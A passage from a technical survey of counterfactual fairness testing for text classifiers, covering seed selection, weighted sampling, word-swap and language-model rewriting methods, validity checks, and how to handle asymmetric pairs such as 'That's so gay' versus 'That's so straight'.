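A limit of ten tokens excludes most comments in the two Wikipedia-based collections, which average about 80 words. The sensitive token also makes up a tenth of a ten-word comment, so swapping it will probably move the score more than it would in a long one. The gap on short comments is therefore likely to overstate the gap on ordinary ones. A tester could check this by adding a second group of longer comments, say 50 to 100 words each, and reading those pairs by hand.

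To find enough seeds, Garg and colleagues took them from a different internet forum, where words for groups were more common than in the training data. This made the test more informative and showed how the model behaved on text from a new source. But the forum data are private, so other researchers can't repeat the measurement or see what the commenters were discussing.

### Texts in which the sensitive token matters most

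Most real seeds don't flip, so a tester who wants failures may prefer to start with texts in which the classifier already relies on the sensitive token. ExpGA, the tool by Fan and colleagues, finds them with an explanation method, a program that estimates how much each word contributed to a classifier's output. For text they used SHAP, which divides a score into an average score plus one contribution for each word:

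score = average score + contribution of word 1 + contribution of word 2 + …

Suppose the average score is 0.10 and "Some people are Muslim" scores 0.46. If "Muslim" contributes 0.30 and the other three words contribute 0.06 in total, "Muslim" ranks first. ExpGA accepts a text as a seed if its highest-ranking sensitive token is above a cut-off rank. A looser cut-off gives more seeds, but the sensitive token matters less in them.

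Fan and colleagues set the cut-off separately for each dataset. They drew 100 texts at random, sorted them by the rank of the sensitive token and used the rank of the 20th text as the cut-off, so that about 20% of texts would qualify. The cut-off was rank 20 for both of their film review collections. In one, the average review has 210 words, so a token in the top 20 is fairly important. In the other, the average is only 19 words, so almost any review that contains a sensitive token qualifies, however little the token matters.

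The method needs only the classifier's output probabilities, so it works on models whose internals are hidden. But it must run the classifier many times to explain each text, and it can miss failures when the original text names a favoured group. In "Some people are Christian", the word "Christian" adds little or nothing to the toxicity score and may rank low, even though replacing it with "Muslim" would raise the score sharply. A tester can reduce this problem by running the method on the counterfactual texts as well as the original.

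### Texts written by a language model

Language models can write any number of seeds about any group, in a more natural style than templates. GPT-3 wrote the statements in ToxiGen, a collection of harmless and hateful statements about 13 minority groups. *Safety-Flag* takes its example of a false alarm, the sentence about coming out to one's parents, from this collection.

Jin and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to generate messages of a given kind about a given group, such as neutral factual statements about Muslims. A second model checked whether each message fitted the request, and 4,731 of 5,874 passed. In a sample of the final set, human raters agreed with the intended label, hateful or not, for about 93% of messages. GPT-3.5 was especially unreliable at producing neutral statements, which testers need to check for false alarms, and often produced praise instead.

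Model-written texts also tend to fit the group they are about, which makes them realistic but makes it hard to swap in another group. In one neutral sentence, GPT-3.5 wrote that transgender people experience gender dysphoria, which becomes false if "transgender" is replaced with "gay". Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by having a model write both texts of a pair together. Each pair starts from a topic and two groups, such as emotional sensitivity for the topic and gay men and straight men for the groups. They took 1,508 such combinations from an existing set of stereotypes and stopped asking for new prompts when three in a row added almost no new vocabulary.

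Pairs not made by a mechanical swap need checking for other differences. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes checking a set of 9,450 prompts by removing the word for race, correcting "a" and "an", and comparing what remains. Of 1,890 groups of prompts meant to differ only by race, 1,729 (91%) also differed in other words.

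Having a model edit real texts seems safer than having it write new ones. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that a human reviewer judged 49 of 50 edited Civil Comments texts to have kept their true label. All 50 had already passed an automatic check.

Even good texts written by a model are not a sample of real comments. Parziale and colleagues drew random samples of their pairs with a margin of error of 5 percentage points, which requires about 385 pairs if the supply is large. That margin applies only to the pairs their model wrote about stereotypes, not to the questions people ask. Other generators are designed to cause failures. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), for example, presents a way to produce realistic questions that bring out biased answers.

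### Finding faults and measuring how common they are

Picking seeds that are likely to fail finds more faults for the same effort, but the failure rate then depends on the choice of seeds as well as on the classifier. In Zhang and colleagues' first Wikipedia network, 24 of 450 race seeds (5.3%) flipped, compared with about 93% of the texts that their program made by altering known failures. Only the 5.3% figure is evidence of how often ordinary comments fail.

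*Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) contrasts "debug testing", which looks for failures in order to fix them, with operational testing, which estimates how well a system will do in use. One sample can serve both purposes if the tester knows each text's probability of selection. *Active Testing* (2021) explains that choosing the texts a model is least sure about will probably overestimate its error, and corrects for this by weighting. With the usual weight, the inverse of the selection probability, which *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) also describes, the estimated flip rate is

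(1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

where N is the number of texts in the population, yᵢ is 1 if seed i flips and 0 if it doesn't, and πᵢ is the probability of choosing that seed.

A population of 10,000 comments might include 2,000 in which the sensitive token ranks high. If 30% of these flip and only 3% of the other 8,000 do, the true flip rate is 840 in 10,000, or 8.4%. A tester draws 400 seeds from the first group and 100 from the second, and finds 120 and 3 flips respectively. The unweighted rate is 123 in 500, or 24.6%. Each seed from the first group represents five comments and each from the second represents 80, so the weighted count is 120 × 5 + 3 × 80 = 840, which matches the true count.

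Weighting works only if every text had some chance of selection. A strict cut-off like ExpGA's excludes every text below it, and weighting cannot correct for that. Testing even a modest random sample of the texts below the cut-off would solve this.

Several tools for testing models on tabular data, such as loan applications, sort the records into clusters of similar ones and take seeds from each cluster in turn, to cover more kinds of case. Ma, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances*, point out that such seeds contain few failures, because failures are rare and the choice within each cluster is random. They trained a second model on data with altered protected attributes and looked for records on which the two models disagreed. They then confirmed which of these records were failures, grouped the failures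 by their SHAP explanations, and picked seeds from each group for variety. Existing search tools found 3,038 failures on average from these seeds, compared with 1,803 from their usual seeds.

A tester could do the same with comments by training a second classifier on swapped texts, but this would double the computation needed for training. Clustering by topic takes less computation and would stop one long argument from supplying half the seeds. It can also help with estimates if the tester weights each cluster by its size. *DeepSample* (2024) discusses several sampling methods of this kind for estimating a neural network's accuracy.

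### A sampling plan for religion

For most purposes, the best main sample is a random sample of real texts, stratified by token and by true label. Stratifying means dividing the texts into groups and drawing a set number from each. Balancing the sample by religion or race alone is not enough. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) uses 2,000 Civil Comments texts, half of which mention Black people and half White people. Overall, 29.4% are toxic, but an equal split by race doesn't guarantee enough toxic texts for each group.

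Suppose that a news site wants to test its filter on religion and has a year of comments with labels from human raters. The tester could proceed as follows:

1. Define the population as all distinct comments from that year with at least one listed token for religion. Count "Muslim" and "Muslims" together, and likewise for the other groups.
2. Put a comment that names several religions in the stratum of the rarest one, so that each comment belongs to only one stratum.
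3. Divide each stratum into toxic and harmless comments by the raters' labels. The filter's own labels won't do, because they may contain the bias under test.
4. Draw 200 comments at random from each stratum, or take them all if there are fewer.
5. Record how many comments each seed stands for.

With invented but plausible counts, the sample would look like this:

| Token | True label | Comments available | Seeds drawn | Comments per seed |
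|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | harmless | 6,000 | 200 | 30 |
| Christian | toxic | 600 | 200 | 3 |
| Muslim | harmless | 2,400 | 200 | 12 |
| Muslim | toxic | 800 | 200 | 4 |
| Jewish | harmless | 1,500 | 200 | 7.5 |
| Jewish | toxic | 300 | 200 | 1.5 |
| Hindu | harmless | 240 | 200 | 1.2 |
| Hindu | toxic | 60 | 60 | 1 |

A simple random sample of the same size, 1,460 seeds, would contain only about 37 comments about Hindus, too few to say much about them.

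Suppose next that, among the harmless seeds, 4 of those about Christians flip, 24 about Muslims, 16 about Jews and 20 about Hindus. The rates are 2%, 12%, 8% and 10%. The plain average, 64 in 800, is 8%. To estimate the rate for all harmless comments about religion on the site, the tester multiplies each count by the number of comments per seed:

(4 × 30 + 24 × 12 + 16 × 7.5 + 20 × 1.2) ÷ 10,140 = 552 ÷ 10,140 ≈ 5.4%.

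The margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points. The weighted figure of 5.4% is lower because most of the site's comments about religion concern Christians, and seeds about Christians seldom flip. The tester should publish the separate rates beside it, since the weighted figure alone would not show the 12% rate for comments about Muslims. The tester should also do a separate calculation for the toxic seeds. If the site has only a handful of comments about Sikhs, the tester can add templates in several wordings or model-written texts about them, but should report those results separately and exclude them from the weighted figure.

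## Making the substitutions

Once the word list and the seeds are ready, a program can make the counterfactual texts. In its basic form it treats each seed as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the seed and record the score and label.
2. Find every word or phrase in the seed that is on the list for the attribute.
3. Replace one of these tokens with another value of the attribute, leaving the rest of the text alone.
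4. Run the classifier on this copy and compare the result with the seed's.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other value, and then for every other token.

Zhang and colleagues' program works this way but stops at the first label flip, since one flip makes the seed a discriminatory sample. Stopping early saves little computation when most seeds pass. In the network where 31 of 1,000 country seeds produced a flip, each of the other 969 needed at least 159 copies, one for every other country on the list, or more than 154,000 classifier runs in total. Stopping early also leaves the tester without the scores needed to calculate an average gap.

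### How the number of copies grows

The number of copies depends on the number of values on the list, m, and the number of different listed tokens in the text, k. Replacing one token at a time gives k(m − 1) copies. Trying every combination of values gives mᵏ − 1. For a list of 160 countries, with each token occurring once, the numbers are:

| Listed tokens in the text | Copies, one token at a time | Copies, every combination |
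|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 159 |
| 2 | 318 | 25,599 |
| 3 | 477 | 4,095,999 |

If every run costs money, as with many commercial language models, a tester may prefer to try a random sample of the replacements. A sample is fine for estimating an average difference but poor for ruling out a failure. If only one of the 159 other countries changes the label, a random sample of 20 will include that country about one time in eight.

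### Replacing every occurrence

Replacing only one occurrence of a repeated word can change a text's meaning. For example, "Muslims here are tired of hearing what Muslims believe" becomes "Jews here are tired of hearing what Muslims believe", which is a complaint about another religion. Replacing both occurrences avoids this.

Garg and colleagues exchange the two words, so "Muslims and Christians both live here" becomes "Christians and Muslims both live here". A one-way replacement would give "Christians and Christians both live here". Exchanging words produces almost as many copies as replacing one token at a time (317 instead of 318 for two tokens and 160 countries). However, it also reverses who did what to whom, so a true sentence about one group conquering another can become false.

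When retraining their model, Garg and colleagues used a looser rule that replaced each sensitive token with a randomly chosen one. This gives more variety, but a comment contrasting two groups can end up contrasting two quite different groups, or a group with itself.

### Changing related words together

None of these rules can handle "Christians go to church" if the list contains only names for believers. Swapping in "Jews" gives "Jews go to church", which is false as a general statement. If the score rises, the cause may be the mismatch between "Jews" and "church" rather than bias against Jews. The unchanged word can also hide a bias. A filter that associates "mosque" with toxic comments might give "Muslims go to church" a low score and "Muslims go to mosque" a high one. Garg and colleagues mention "Jews go to temple" as the proper counterpart, which takes two substitutions.

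Lohia swaps several sensitive tokens in the same text, both separately and in combination. For example, "She is going to church" has three copies, one with "he", one with "temple" and one with both. Lohia's lists allow four replacements for "Christians" (Hindus, Muslims, Sikhs and Jews) and three for "church" (mosque, temple and synagogue). If the program chooses each at random, there are 12 possible pairs, and most are mismatched, such as "Hindus go to synagogue". A tester can prevent this by grouping the words by religion, so that the program always pairs "Muslims" with "mosque" and "Jews" with "synagogue".

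On comments from a Jigsaw dataset, changing words in combination raised the share of seeds with at least one flip from 4.47% to 6.83% for race, from 2.37% to 5.62% for nationality and from 1.93% to 2.33% for religion. Lohia's method tries all the single swaps as well as the combinations, so the rate could not have fallen. The extra copies cause extra flips, but the increase doesn't show how many of those copies are valid.

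*HINTER* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025), a test of 18 language models that changes two attributes at once, provides better evidence that combinations matter. In 16.62% of the cases where a double swap changed a model's answer, neither swap did so alone. GPT-3.5, for instance, classified one film review as negative, and still did so when "British" became "Pakistani" or when "people" became "trans women". With both changes, it classified the review as positive. Two small effects can add up to such a change without any special prejudice against the combination. If a score is 0.40, the threshold is 0.50 and each swap adds 0.06, only the two together will flip the label. Comparing scores as well as labels would reveal the smaller shifts.

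Lohia saves effort by skipping combinations of words from grammatically separate parts of a text. For "She is going to church, a white guy will be there too", this produces six copies instead of 15. This assumes that such words do not interact, but a classifier processes the whole text at once, and the two words in the GPT-3.5 example were in different parts of the review.

Lohia also tried replacing words that matter to the classifier's decision with their opposites, so that "He is a polite white man" could become "She is a rude black woman". This found more flips, but it is not a test of bias, because a classifier should react when "polite" becomes "rude".

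### Rewriting with a language model

A tester can ask a language model to rewrite the whole text instead of using a list of word swaps. Fryer and colleagues gave LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, a comment and an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims". The model produced up to 16 rewrites of each comment. A program discarded those that differed too much from the original or still seemed to mention Islam, and kept the highest-ranked of the rest.

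They compared this with three other methods on 200 comments from Civil Comments. Each comment had 10 to 45 words. At least 80% of the dataset's raters had marked it as referring to Islam, and at most 10% had called it toxic. One method deleted the listed words and another replaced them with Christian counterparts. The third used Polyjuice, an earlier text generator based on GPT-2. Three of the researchers then rated the copies without knowing which method had produced them. To be acceptable, a copy had to be fluent, contain no reference to Islam, deserve the same label as the original and stay reasonably close to it in meaning.

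| Method | Copies rated | Fluent | No reference to Islam | Acceptable overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting listed words | 200 | 46.6% | 87.6% | 33.0% |
| Swapping listed words | 200 | 96.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| Polyjuice | 162 | 71.2% | 15.4% | 10.5% |
| Rewriting with LaMDA | 191 | 95.7% | 71.1% | 62.3% |

The simple word swap did best, but it had the advantage that Fryer and colleagues had found its keywords by counting words in the same dataset, and had paired 15 words about Islam with Christian ones by hand, including "sharia" with "canon law". For Judaism they had only four pairs, and left words such as "Israel" unchanged. In a smaller comparison, the word swap produced acceptable copies for 16 of 20 comments about Islam but only 10 of 20 about Judaism. LaMDA's rewrites were acceptable for 58.5% and 50.5% respectively, on about 95 comments each. Much of LaMDA's failure was due to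 how its rewrites were ranked. For 105 of the 200 comments in that comparison whose top-ranked rewrite failed, one of the researchers found a plausible rewrite further down.

Word swaps missed indirect references. The writer of one comment argued that headscarves are a cultural choice because some Muslim women do not wear them. "Headscarves" was not among the keywords, so a word swap would have produced a comment about Christian women and headscarves. LaMDA instead changed the headscarves to yarmulkes and a Muslim woman to a Jewish man. In another comment, it replaced the abbreviation for a Jewish gun-rights group with "the NRA" and changed the explanation of the abbreviation to match. Word swaps also work poorly for majority groups that people seldom name. A swap can turn "transgender athletes" into "cisgender athletes", but people rarely write that except when discussing transgender people.

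Fryer and colleagues ran the acceptable copies through Perspective. Replacing words about Islam with Christian ones lowered the toxicity score by 0.08 on average, while the rewrites lowered it by 0.15 and deletion by 0.17. They suggest that the classifier may react to any mention of religion, which swapping one religion for another would not show. That is plausible, but the averages come from different sets of comments, because each method failed on different ones. In the smaller comparison, the rewrites also lowered the score more than the word swaps did for Judaism (0.11 against 0.04), but less for sexual orientation (0.25 against 0.28) and transgender identity (0.10 against 0.15). Each of these three word-swap averages comes from ten or fewer copies.

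A rewrite can also change more than the group. LaMDA turned "born transgender" into "born left-handed", and Fryer and colleagues' rules allow changes of this kind. Comparing the scores of these two versions tests whether mentioning the group raises the score, but not whether the classifier treats two groups alike. To test that, the tester should name the new group in the instruction and ask the model to change nothing else.

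The wording of the instruction also affects the results. Parziale and colleagues first described the task in a single block of text and got unrelated prompts instead of pairs. Numbered steps and a worked example fixed this, but the model may copy details from the examples. When Fryer and colleagues used examples about transgender people, one of which mentioned a weightlifter from New Zealand, the rewrites of 100 comments contained 31 references to weightlifters and 22 to New Zealand. General examples about other subjects produced neither. LaMDA dates from 2022, and current models probably follow such instructions better, but their rewrites still need checking.

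### Faults that make a pair invalid

A pair is invalid if the copy differs from the seed in more than the group named, or if it is something nobody would write. Here are some typical faults:

| Fault | Seed | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Word in another sense | Jordan scored 40 points | Kuwait scored 40 points |
| Part of a name | I support Black Lives Matter | I support White Lives Matter |
| Broken grammar | She is a Nigerian nurse | She is a Indian nurse |
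| Absurd statement | The imam greeted the Muslim visitors at his mosque | The imam greeted the Muslim visitors at his synagogue |
| Changed fact | Nigeria left the British Empire in 1960 | Peru left the British Empire in 1960 |
| Changed quotation | Hath not a Jew eyes? | Hath not a Hindu eyes? |

Words with several senses are the most common problem for race and country. "Black" and "white" are usually colours, "Georgia" is also an American state, and "Chad" is also a first name. If the program converts text to lower case before searching, it will also match "turkey" the food and "china" the porcelain. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not filter out such words without manual labelling. Seeds that use a word in another sense can lower or raise the failure rate. Changing "a black car" to "a white car" will seldom flip the label, which lowers the rate, but changing it to "an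 Asian car" may confuse the classifier enough to raise it.

Swapping words within names causes larger errors. White supremacists have used "White Lives Matter" as a slogan, so a filter that scores it higher than "Black Lives Matter" may be right to do so. The original line from *The Merchant of Venice* probably appears many times in a large language model's training data, so the model may score it as a famous quotation, which the altered copy is not.

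Whether a false statement matters depends on the classifier. A toxicity filter should pass both sentences about the British Empire, since neither is rude, but a misinformation filter should treat them differently. Fryer and colleagues told raters to ignore a text's truth when judging whether it deserved the same toxicity label. The raters still had to reject texts that contradicted themselves, such as "Christians want to impose sharia law on the country."

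### Automatic checks

Standard language-processing tools can remove many of these faults. Named entity recognition marks the names of people, places and organisations, so it can usually distinguish a player called Jordan from the country and keep the program from altering "Black Lives Matter". Part-of-speech tagging separates the adjective "Polish" from the verb "polish", but it does not help with "black car" and "black man", where "black" is an adjective both times. A dependency parser, which works out which words modify which, can find the noun that "black" describes, so the program can replace "black" only when that noun refers to people. A tester can also ask a language model which sense a word has and check a sample of its answers.

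Swapping words without breaking the grammar is harder in languages with more inflection than English. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* describes two automatic methods, one of which sorted the words into adjectives and nouns and replaced each with another of the same kind. This avoided most mistakes, but it turned "speak Dutch" into "speak Latina", and it failed on words that can be either an adjective or a noun, such as the Dutch for "Chinese".

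The other method used a fluency score, the log-likelihood that the language model GPT-2 assigned to the sentence:

log P(x) = Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Each term measures how predictable a word is from the words before it. The program kept a copy only if its total was at least as high as the original's. Some copies with wrong adjective endings passed, and so did one that changed "coming out as female" to "coming out as young".

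Such a filter can also bias the test. A rare group name is less predictable than a common one, so it lowers the total even in a good sentence. The Dutch researchers give the example of a demand that all Moroccans go back to their country. The filter is more likely to accept "Turks" than "Germans" as a replacement, because people in the Netherlands say such things about Turks more often. It would therefore tend to remove comparisons with groups that rarely face such abuse, and those comparisons may show some of the largest differences in score.

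Souani and colleagues compared the grammatical structure of each copy with that of the original and rejected copies that differed too much. This reduced the number of invalid test cases about tenfold. But a swap can change a sentence's meaning without changing its structure. In one of their published failures, "so funny and cute" in a film review had become "so funny and manly". Both "cute" and "manly" are adjectives, but only "cute" is clearly praise.

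*Astraea* (Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, 2020), a tool that builds test sentences from grammatical rules, also shows the gap between grammar and sense. According to the program Grammarly, 97.4% of its sentences were grammatically correct, but in a study with 205 people they were only 81% as meaningful as sentences written by humans.

Measures of similarity are even less useful for checking a single swap. Zhang and colleagues used several, including the Jaccard coefficient, to argue that their program's texts were valid. This coefficient is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. If one word changes in a comment of 80 distinct words, the coefficient is 79/81, or about 0.98, whether or not the new word makes sense.

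### Reading a sample

Automatic checks miss enough invalid pairs that someone needs to read at least a sample. In Fryer and colleagues' main comparison, about 29% of LaMDA's rewrites still referred to Islam after a classifier trained to detect such references had passed them. In *BTC-SAM* (2025), language models wrote test cases for sentiment classifiers. Automatic filters removed 1,279 of these (17.61%), and two of the researchers then removed another 635 by hand, about a tenth of the rest.

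Reading only the pairs that flipped gives a misleading rate, because some of the others are invalid too. Suppose 60 of 1,000 pairs flip, a rate of 6%. The tester reads all 60 and rejects 24 as invalid. The tester then reads a random sample of 200 from the other 940 and finds 20 invalid, so about 94 of the 940 probably are. The corrected rate is 36 ÷ (1,000 − 24 − 94), or about 4.1%. Reviewers should not know which pairs flipped, or they may judge those more strictly.

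### BiasFinder and its fluency study

Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *BiasFinder*, combined several of these tools to turn real film reviews and tweets into templates. To test for bias by country of origin, their program changes a person's name instead of a word such as "Nigerian":

1. Named entity recognition finds the names of people in the text.
2. Coreference resolution, which links expressions that refer to the same thing, connects each name to later words such as "she" and "her".
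3. The program keeps the text only if it refers to exactly one person and the pronouns agree on that person's gender.
4. It replaces the name with a slot and fills the slot with names of the same gender from different countries. The list has 52 names, one male and one female from each of 26 countries.
5. It runs the sentiment classifier on the resulting texts and reports pairs with different labels.

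The program compares the copies with one another, not with the original review, so any awkwardness from the editing affects both texts in a pair.

The researchers also made versions of their tool for gender and occupation, and asked two native English speakers to rate how fluent the copies were. The raters scored 384 random copies from each of the three versions (country, gender and occupation) and 384 from MT-NLP, an earlier tool for testing gender bias, without knowing which tool had made them. A score of 1 meant that the altered part looked absurd or inconsistent, and 3 meant that it read naturally. The average scores were 3.00 for country, 2.61 for gender, 1.77 for occupation and 2.03 for MT-NLP. The raters' agreement was moderate (0.55, where 1 is perfect). For occupation, one rater's average was 1.46 and the other's was 2.08.

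The occupation copies scored 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 3, below the midpoint of 2. Asyrofi and colleagues call them passable because they take the midpoint to be 1.5. One copy changed the "driver of the tour car" to its "secretary". The country copies scored higher, largely because one name fits almost anywhere that another does. Fluent copies can still be false. In one pair, a review said that universities across Germany had studied the ideas of a German jazz musician, whose name had become Waabberi in one copy and Keyghobad in the other.

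### One seed from start to finish

Suppose a tester has this seed, which people judge harmless: "Our Muslim neighbours walk to the mosque every week and leave their black car outside." The religion list contains Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu and atheist, with a place of worship for each except atheist.

The program finds "Muslim" and "mosque" on the religion list and "black" on the race list. The parser shows that "black" describes the car, so the program leaves it alone and does not use the seed in the race test. It then changes the two religious words together:

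| Replacements | Decision | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the seed) | | 0.34 |
| Christian, church | Keep | 0.15 |
| Jewish, synagogue | Keep | 0.27 |
| Hindu, temple | Keep | 0.32 |
| atheist, (no counterpart) | Reject | Not run |

The program rejects the last copy because atheists have no place of worship to substitute for "mosque". Leaving that word unchanged would give "Our atheist neighbours walk to the mosque every week", which is possible but so strange that a change in score would be weak evidence of bias. A reviewer reads the other three copies and finds nothing wrong.

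With these invented scores and a threshold of 0.3, the filter labels the seed and the Hindu copy as toxic and the Christian and Jewish copies as harmless. The label flips in two of the three valid pairs, so the seed is a discriminatory sample.

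## Deciding which pairs should get the same answer

A swap can produce a natural sentence that should get a different label from the seed. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People often use "gay" as an insult online but hardly ever use "straight" as one, so it is reasonable for a toxicity filter to score "That's so gay" higher. They call such a pair an asymmetric counterfactual. A tester who counts the difference as a failure mistakes a correct result for bias.

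Their other example is "black power" and "white power". Black Power was a political movement, while "white power" is a slogan of white supremacists, so swapping "black" for "white" can make a harmless comment toxic.

Asymmetry can also come from a stereotype that attaches to only one religion. *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2020) mentions comments that call a Muslim a terrorist because of their religion. People do not usually apply that stereotype to Jews, so changing "Muslim" to "Jew" changes what the comment conveys. The effect is clearer when the sentence contains no rude words. "Of course he's good with money, he's Jewish" repeats an old antisemitic stereotype, but changing "Jewish" to "Buddhist" makes the sentence puzzling instead.

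### Three kinds of pair

Before scoring, the tester needs to sort the pairs by whether the group named makes a difference to the right answer:

| Does the group matter? | Example pair | How to use the pair |
|---|---|---|
| No | "Some people are Muslim" / "Some people are Christian" | Count a label flip as a failure |
| Yes, it changes the true label | "That's so gay" / "That's so straight" | Leave it out of the flip rate, but check that the right text scores higher |
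| Informed people disagree | "All Moroccans are troublemakers" / "All Dutch are troublemakers" | Report it separately |

The pair about Moroccans comes from *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, which holds that a fair model should rate both sentences equally hateful because they are equally negative. Someone could agree on all the facts and still object to giving both sentences the same label, because Moroccans in the Netherlands are a minority who often face this kind of abuse, while the Dutch are the majority.

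The definition the filter is supposed to apply settles some of these cases. *To Jev or Not?* (2026), an evaluation of models for hate speech moderation, lists the definitions behind several datasets. One requires the target to be a vulnerable, marginalized or discriminated-against group, while another covers hatred toward any targeted social group. If any group can be a target, "I hate Muslims" and "I hate Christians" are both hate speech. If the target must be a vulnerable group, the sentence about Christians may not count in a mostly Christian country, which would make the pair asymmetric.

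In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) sorted 2,582 pairs of chatbot prompts in a similar way. The prompts in each pair differed only in race (black or white) or gender.

- In 1,737 pairs (67%), both prompts should get the same answer. An example is a request for cooking instructions.
- In 379 pairs (15%), the answers should differ, as when a user asks for notable female or male filmmakers.
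- In 466 pairs (18%), either approach is acceptable, as with advice before a blind date.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, assigned the labels under a policy that the researchers had developed with domain experts. The figures therefore show how one policy sorts the pairs, not how people would, and the researchers call the underlying judgements contestable. But the policy's approach to disagreement is worth copying. It treats most requests as deserving the same answer by default, and anyone who labels a pair as different must cite the specific content that should differ. This makes it harder for a tester to explain away an embarrassing failure.

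### Testing mainly with harmless seeds

Sorting every pair by hand is slow, so Garg and colleagues instead required equal scores mainly when the seed was harmless.

First, seeds differ in how many asymmetric pairs they produce. Some comments are toxic only because they attack or stereotype a vulnerable group, and most swaps make them harmless. With a list of ten religions, all nine pairs from the seed "Of course he's good with money, he's Jewish" may be asymmetric, while the same sentence about a Buddhist produces only one asymmetric pair, the swap to "Jewish".

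The second reason is that stereotypes about a group are more likely to appear in toxic comments attacking that group than in harmless comments about another one. The sentence about the Buddhist will therefore seldom appear as a seed.

Ratings by Fryer and colleagues support the rule. They used only harmless seeds, partly because many toxic comments are toxic only because of a slur and become harmless when it is replaced. When they replaced words about Islam with Christian ones, they judged that every copy deserved the same label as its seed. However, swaps in the other direction, from the majority religion to a minority one, are more likely to turn a harmless comment into an attack on a vulnerable group.

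The rule has exceptions. A harmless comment about black power can become toxic when the swap produces "white power", so someone still needs to check the harmless seeds. Garg and colleagues also warn that the rule may not apply to other tasks, such as sentiment classification, where asymmetric pairs do not necessarily divide as clearly by label.

Garg and colleagues also examined what happens when a model treats asymmetric pairs alike. They compared their original model with one retrained to give both texts of a pair nearly the same score. Among toxic test comments with a sensitive token, the original model correctly classified 83 that the retrained model got wrong. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual. The retrained model correctly classified another 20 that the original got wrong, and none of these had an asymmetric counterfactual.

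If the judgements are reliable, chance alone would produce such an uneven split only about once in a thousand times. The split arises because a model that has learned to disregard the name of a group will probably miss a comment that is toxic only because of the group it names. But the other 56 lost comments, about two thirds of the total, had no asymmetric counterfactual, so asymmetry explains only part of the loss. The count also rests on the judgement of one person, an author of the paper.

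Garg and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by equalising scores only for harmless comments during training, but the model learned to treat the group words as nearly interchangeable in toxic comments too. Its counterfactual token fairness gap on toxic comments was 0.029, compared with 0.241 for the original model. A tester who looks only at the average gap would see an improvement, even though the model may no longer distinguish "black power" from "white power". Some asymmetric pairs are therefore worth keeping in the test, to check that their scores still differ in the right direction.

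### Using a language model to find asymmetric pairs

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tried to find asymmetric pairs automatically, using the fact that language models learn common stereotypes from their training text. In a sentence about terrorism, for example, GPT-2 tends to give "Muslim" a higher probability than the names of other groups. If a swap makes a sentence less likely, the sentence was probably about the original group in particular. They replaced the group named in each text with the others on a list of 77 terms, kept the copies that were at least as likely as the original according to GPT-2, and treated the rest as asymmetric. The Dutch study later borrowed this filter.

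*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an abusive demand that Mexicans go back to their countries. Replacing "Mexicans" with "Hispanics" should preserve the hate speech label, but replacing it with "women" should not.

They applied the method to about two million posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. The original group ranked as the most likely one in only 2.9% of posts and in the top tenth in 13.9%, compared with 10% for a random ranking. So the wording of most posts did not strongly indicate which group they named.

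Three annotators, all authors on the paper, then checked the method in two ways. First, they tried to guess the missing group from four choices in 500 posts where the original group had ranked first. They were right 74.9% of the time, far above the 25% expected by chance, so these posts did point to a particular group.

The other check is closer to what a tester needs. For 250 posts, the annotators chose which of two replacements better preserved the sentence's hatefulness and likelihood. They agreed with one another fairly well (0.71 after correcting for chance), but they agreed with GPT-2's choice only 63.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

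The filter did help in training. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained hate speech detectors to give similar scores to both texts in each pair it kept. On template sentences, where the group should not matter, the average gap in scores fell from 1.99 to 0.87 for the detector trained on Gab posts. (The gap can exceed 1 because they measured it before converting scores to probabilities.) Its F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts caught with the share of flagged posts that were hateful, stayed at 73.3%. When they instead used all swaps of non-hateful posts, in line with Garg and colleagues' rule, the gap was almost unchanged at 1.98 and the F1 score fell to 70.0%.

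It is less clear whether the filter preserved differences that should remain. In the 2020 paper, the researchers expected a good model to show a larger gap on stereotyped sentences, because those pairs were asymmetric. Instead, the gap fell from 0.50 to 0.04, the same level as for ordinary pairs. They suggested this was partly because stereotypes are not always hateful. In the 2021 paper, they counted a smaller gap on such sentences as an improvement.

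The rule also has a logical flaw as a way of choosing test pairs, because its verdict depends on which text comes first. If a sentence is more likely with "Mexicans" than with "Hispanics", the rule accepts the change from "Hispanics" to "Mexicans" but rejects the reverse, although the two texts are the same. A tester could fix this by keeping a pair only if the two log-likelihoods are close:

|log P(x) − log P(x′)| ≤ δ,

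where x and x′ are the two texts and δ is a tolerance chosen by checking a sample of pairs by hand.

Even so, likelihood measures what people commonly write, which is not the same as what deserves equal treatment. The filter can also discard many copies. In the Dutch study, it kept 49,104 of more than 220,000 possible copies. It is probably most useful for deciding which pairs people should read first.

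### Asking people

In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022), Dorner, Peychev and colleagues asked people which pairs should be treated the same. They made 720 pairs from Civil Comments, with equal numbers switching between men and women, Christians and Muslims, and black and white people. A third of the pairs were made by swapping words, a third by GPT-3 and a third by another text generator. Nine US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged each pair.

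The question was whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other. Workers could choose one of four answers:

- It would be unfair, and both comments ought to be treated the same way.
- Deleting only comment A would be more justifiable.
- Deleting only comment B would be more justifiable.
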